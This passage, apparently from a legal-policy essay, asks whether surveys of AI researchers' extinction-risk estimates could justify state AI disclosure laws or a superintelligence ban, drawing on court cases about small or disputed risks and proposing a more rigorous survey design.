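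The best evidence that testing works came from the companies. The Senate analysis quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling senators that the company had spent more than six months testing and improving GPT-4 before its release. Outside experts had found problems, including information about weapons, and OpenAI had made changes in response. Seven large AI companies had also promised the White House in 2023 to test their systems internally and externally. A company that has said this can hardly argue that testing is useless, but it can argue that a legal duty adds nothing to what it already does, as the American Innovators Network says of the RAISE Act.

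### Three cases about small or disputed probabilities

In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the Benzene case, the Supreme Court considered how large a risk justifies an expensive rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the legal limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia, but OSHA's evidence came mostly from workers exposed to much more than 10 parts per million. The agency assumed that no amount of a carcinogen is safe and chose the lowest limit that industry could feasibly meet.

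The Court struck the limit down. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for a plurality, read the statute as requiring OSHA to find that workers faced a significant risk under the old limit and that the new one would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly would not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well see a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly breathing petrol vapour as significant.

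Even the estimates a developer would quote are high by that measure. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent is almost four in a thousand. But the college graduates who answered in odds gave a median of 1 in 30 million, which falls between Stevens's examples, in a range where he offered no guidance.

Stevens wrote that OSHA did not need certainty and could make cautious assumptions if "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. A state could cite ESPAI to show that many reputable researchers take the danger seriously. The developer would answer that "thought" means reasoning, and that a list of percentages contains none. I think the developer has the stronger argument unless the state also calls researchers who can explain their estimates.

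OSHA eventually adopted its limit of 1 part per million in 1987, after calculating the risk from studies of exposed workers. A state cannot calculate the risk of extinction this way, because there are no earlier victims to count. In dissent, Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that the plurality had made workers bear the burden of scientific uncertainty, and a state could make the same objection on behalf of the public.

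The Benzene case interprets one federal statute, so it does not limit what a state legislature may enact. It would matter more to an agency such as the federal AI regulator that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed. If Congress gave that regulator powers in language like OSHA's, a developer could demand a finding of significant risk before every rule.

*Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006) concerned standing, the requirement that a person who sues in federal court has suffered or faces a real injury. An environmental group challenged a rule that let farmers and others keep using methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The added ultraviolet light reaching the ground would cause some additional cases of skin cancer. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., at first dismissed the case because it understood the risk to be about one in 4 billion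 per person per year. On rehearing it looked at the lifetime risk, which the two sides estimated at between 1 in 129,000 and 1 in 200,000. The group had nearly half a million members, so two to four of them would probably get cancer because of the rule. That was enough for standing, though the group then lost on the merits.

The estimate of 0.38 percent is nearly 500 times larger than 1 in 129,000, but this decision would help a citizen suing over AI less than that ratio suggests. The cancer estimate came from a chain of measurable steps, and the judges could be fairly confident that somebody would fall ill, whereas extinction would either kill everyone or not happen. The Supreme Court has also become stricter about standing. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), it refused to let a group establish standing from the statistical likelihood that some of its many members would be harmed.

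*Sancho v. Department of Energy* is the closest American courts have come to a case about the end of the world. In 2008 Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner sued in Hawaii to stop work on the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. They feared it might create microscopic black holes or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth, and argued that the American government, which had helped pay for it, should have prepared an environmental review. The trial judge dismissed the suit without deciding whether their fears were justified. She ruled that the American contribution, $531 million and less than a tenth of the cost, did not make the collider a major federal action.

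The Ninth Circuit affirmed in 2010. It held that a "speculative fear of future harm" is not an injury that lets someone sue, and that the plaintiffs had alleged at most some potential adverse consequences. It also held that the destruction of the Earth would in no way result from the government's failure to write a report, since the United States did not control the collider. The judges did not reason that such a great harm deserved a hearing no matter how unlikely it was.

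A developer in California would quote that decision, and the state would have two good answers. First, Sancho and Wagner asked judges to overrule a government that saw no danger, whereas a developer challenging SB 53 would ask them to overrule a legislature that saw one. Second, the scientific evidence differed, because physicists had reviewed the collider's safety and noted that cosmic rays constantly strike the Earth with greater energy without causing disaster. AI researchers have no equivalent reassurance, and ESPAI is good evidence that many of them are concerned. The Ninth Circuit's remark about the missing report is more troubling for the state, because it would apply to any safety plan that could not plausibly prevent the catastrophe.

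### Multiplying a small chance by an enormous loss

Supporters of AI laws often argue that even a small chance of extinction justifies action because the loss would be so great. Judge Learned Hand used similar reasoning in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a runaway barge. He wrote that an owner is careless if they fail to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm.

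If a law lowered the chance of extinction by one in a million, it would save an expected 8,000 of the about 8 billion people alive. Federal agencies use a value of roughly $10 million per life when they weigh safety rules. At that value, the expected benefit would be $80 billion, far more than publishing safety plans could cost.

The researchers' estimate of the total risk doesn't appear in this calculation and only limits how much a law could achieve. If the risk is 5 percent, a law has to remove one fifty-thousandth of it to achieve a one-in-a-million reduction. If the risk is 0.38 percent, the law has to remove about 1/3,800 of it. If the risk is 1 in 30 million, removing all of it would save an expected 267 lives, worth about $2.7 billion. For a cheap law, disagreement among the surveys matters much less than whether the law reduces the risk at all, which the surveys don't cover.

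The argument also applies to too many risks. By the same multiplication, Sancho and Wagner needed only a one-in-a-million chance of disaster to claim 8,000 expected deaths, and almost anyone can imagine a catastrophe that nobody can prove is less likely than that. A court that accepted the argument would need some way to separate serious risks from invented ones. ESPAI helps with this, since few imagined catastrophes worry half the respondents to a survey of the relevant field.

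The calculation should also include the losses a law would cause. ITIF (2026) objected to the proposed ban on superintelligence, arguing that more capable AI could bring medical breakthroughs, scientific advances and lower costs. If a ban blocked medical progress that would have prevented 1 percent of the world's roughly 60 million deaths each year, 600,000 more people would die each year, or 30 million over fifty years. The ban would have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.375 percentage points to save as many lives. That reduction is less than a tenth of the risk if ESPAI's 5 percent is right, and almost all of it if the superforecasters are right. The 1 percent is invented, and supporters would say that a ban on superintelligence leaves plenty of useful AI. But the example shows that the choice of estimate could decide whether a ban is justified, even though it hardly matters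 for a disclosure law.

A law might even raise the risk. Common Dreams quotes Samuel Marks of Anthropic as saying that developers keep working partly because they believe they are racing against less responsible rivals. If a state stopped only the careful companies, the others might win the race. Sanders's data-centre bill would try to prevent this by forbidding exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws, a ban that no state legislature could impose.

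The expected-loss argument has a poor record in free-speech cases. The Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders in *Dennis v. United States* (1951), and its main opinion adopted another of Hand's formulas, which weighed "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" against the restriction on speech. Under that test, a grave enough danger could justify silencing people who were unlikely to cause it. The Court later adopted a much stricter rule. Since *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when it is meant to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. A duty to publish safety plans is a far milder burden than prison for a political opinion. Even so, a state's lawyer would do better to show a judge evidence of a real danger than to multiply the size of a possible harm by its probability.

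### A disclosure duty compared with a ban

How much of this a state needs depends on what its law demands of developers.

| Law | Main duties | How much the state's case depends on the size of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents | Little, since the duties are fairly cheap and have other uses |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Assess models, hire an outside auditor every year from 2026, and withhold any model with an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage | Moderately, since a developer could lose the use of an expensive model |
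| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, announced in 2026 | Never develop superintelligence, and pause advanced development until a regulator has set rules | Heavily, since the ban would be permanent and the benefits forgone could be large |

A disclosure law can also produce evidence. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services (California Legislature, 2025). Over time, lawmakers would learn from those reports how often AI systems fail dangerously, which they can't learn from ESPAI. ITIF, which opposes bans, told the Senate in 2023 that one of the most necessary steps was to better understand how an existential threat might arise, and a state could quote that statement to defend its reporting rule.

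ESPAI is too weak to justify a ban, and its questions concerned something different. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would cover any system that can match people across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. ESPAI's HLMI has to beat human workers at every task and cost less, so researchers answering that question were considering a much more powerful system than the bill's minimum. ESPAI's question about the pace of progress covered only the next five years, and a permanent ban was not among the options.

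The temporary pause would be easier to defend. It would last until a federal regulator had established safety rules, according to Senator Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). A temporary pause sacrifices less than a permanent one, so a smaller risk could justify it. The details could still change, because the sponsors had not released the full text when they announced the bill (Axios, *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026).

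### A survey that could withstand cross-examination

A legislature that wants better numbers could commission its own survey before it votes. The most useful precedent is a poll on California's AI bill SB 1047 that AIPI, a group that favoured the bill, wrote with an economist who opposed it. In AIPI's earlier *SB 1047 Survey* (2024), 59 percent of respondents supported the bill and 20 percent opposed it, after reading a description that mentioned cyberattacks and biological weapons. Rosenblatt (2024), in *California Statewide Survey regarding AI*, found likely voters worried that such laws would hamper innovation and cost jobs. Critics blamed the wording of the earlier polls for their favourable results. According to AIPI's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll*, more than six in ten voters still supported the bill in the jointly written poll.

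A legislature could ask a university to survey researchers, with one critic and one supporter of AI regulation agreeing on the wording of every question. A developer who disliked the results would then struggle to call the questions loaded, because a critic of regulation had helped write them.

The university should contact fewer people and try much harder to reach them. If it drew 1,000 names at random, paid them well, followed up by telephone and got 600 replies, a result near 50 percent would have a margin of sampling error of about 4 points, which is wider than ESPAI's. But if 58 percent of those 600 gave a particular answer, the true share among all 1,000 would lie between 35 and 75 percent, whatever the others thought. ESPAI's equivalent range for 2023 runs from under 10 percent to over 90. The university could narrow the range further by choosing 100 of the 400 people who hadn't replied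 and pressing them to answer a single question.

A survey meant to inform lawmakers or courts should sample employees of the leading AI companies as a separate group, since many of them publish little, and report their answers separately. It could do the same for specialists in biological weapons, cyberattacks and war, whose knowledge bears on how a failure of AI might kill people.

The main question should use the statute's own definition of harm. For a law like SB 53, it might read: "What is the probability that, between 2027 and 2036, a single incident caused by an AI system will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage?" Extinction and permanent disempowerment should each have their own question, with a definition and a deadline. Respondents should be able to answer "I don't know". The university should ask a random half of them for a percentage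 and the other half for odds, and publish both sets of results even if they differ widely.

The largest remaining gap is evidence about the law's effect. The university could describe the proposed act and ask for the probability of harm with and without it. If each of the 600 people answered only one of these questions, chance could produce a difference of about 8 percentage points between the two groups, so the survey could miss a modest effect. Asking everyone both questions would detect smaller effects, but respondents might guess that the sponsor hoped for a difference and report one. The fairest compromise is to ask everyone both questions in random order, and also ask which part of the act would help and how. The written reasons would be more useful to a judge than the difference between the two percentages.

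A smaller group of respondents should agree to be named, explain their estimates under oath, and answer the developer's questions. The others could remain anonymous. The university should also ask all respondents a few questions about AI progress whose answers will be known before any trial, so that a court can see whether the worried researchers forecast better or worse than the rest.

The university should publish its survey plan before sending the first invitation, release the anonymised data with the results, and repeat the survey every year so that legislators have recent answers when they vote.
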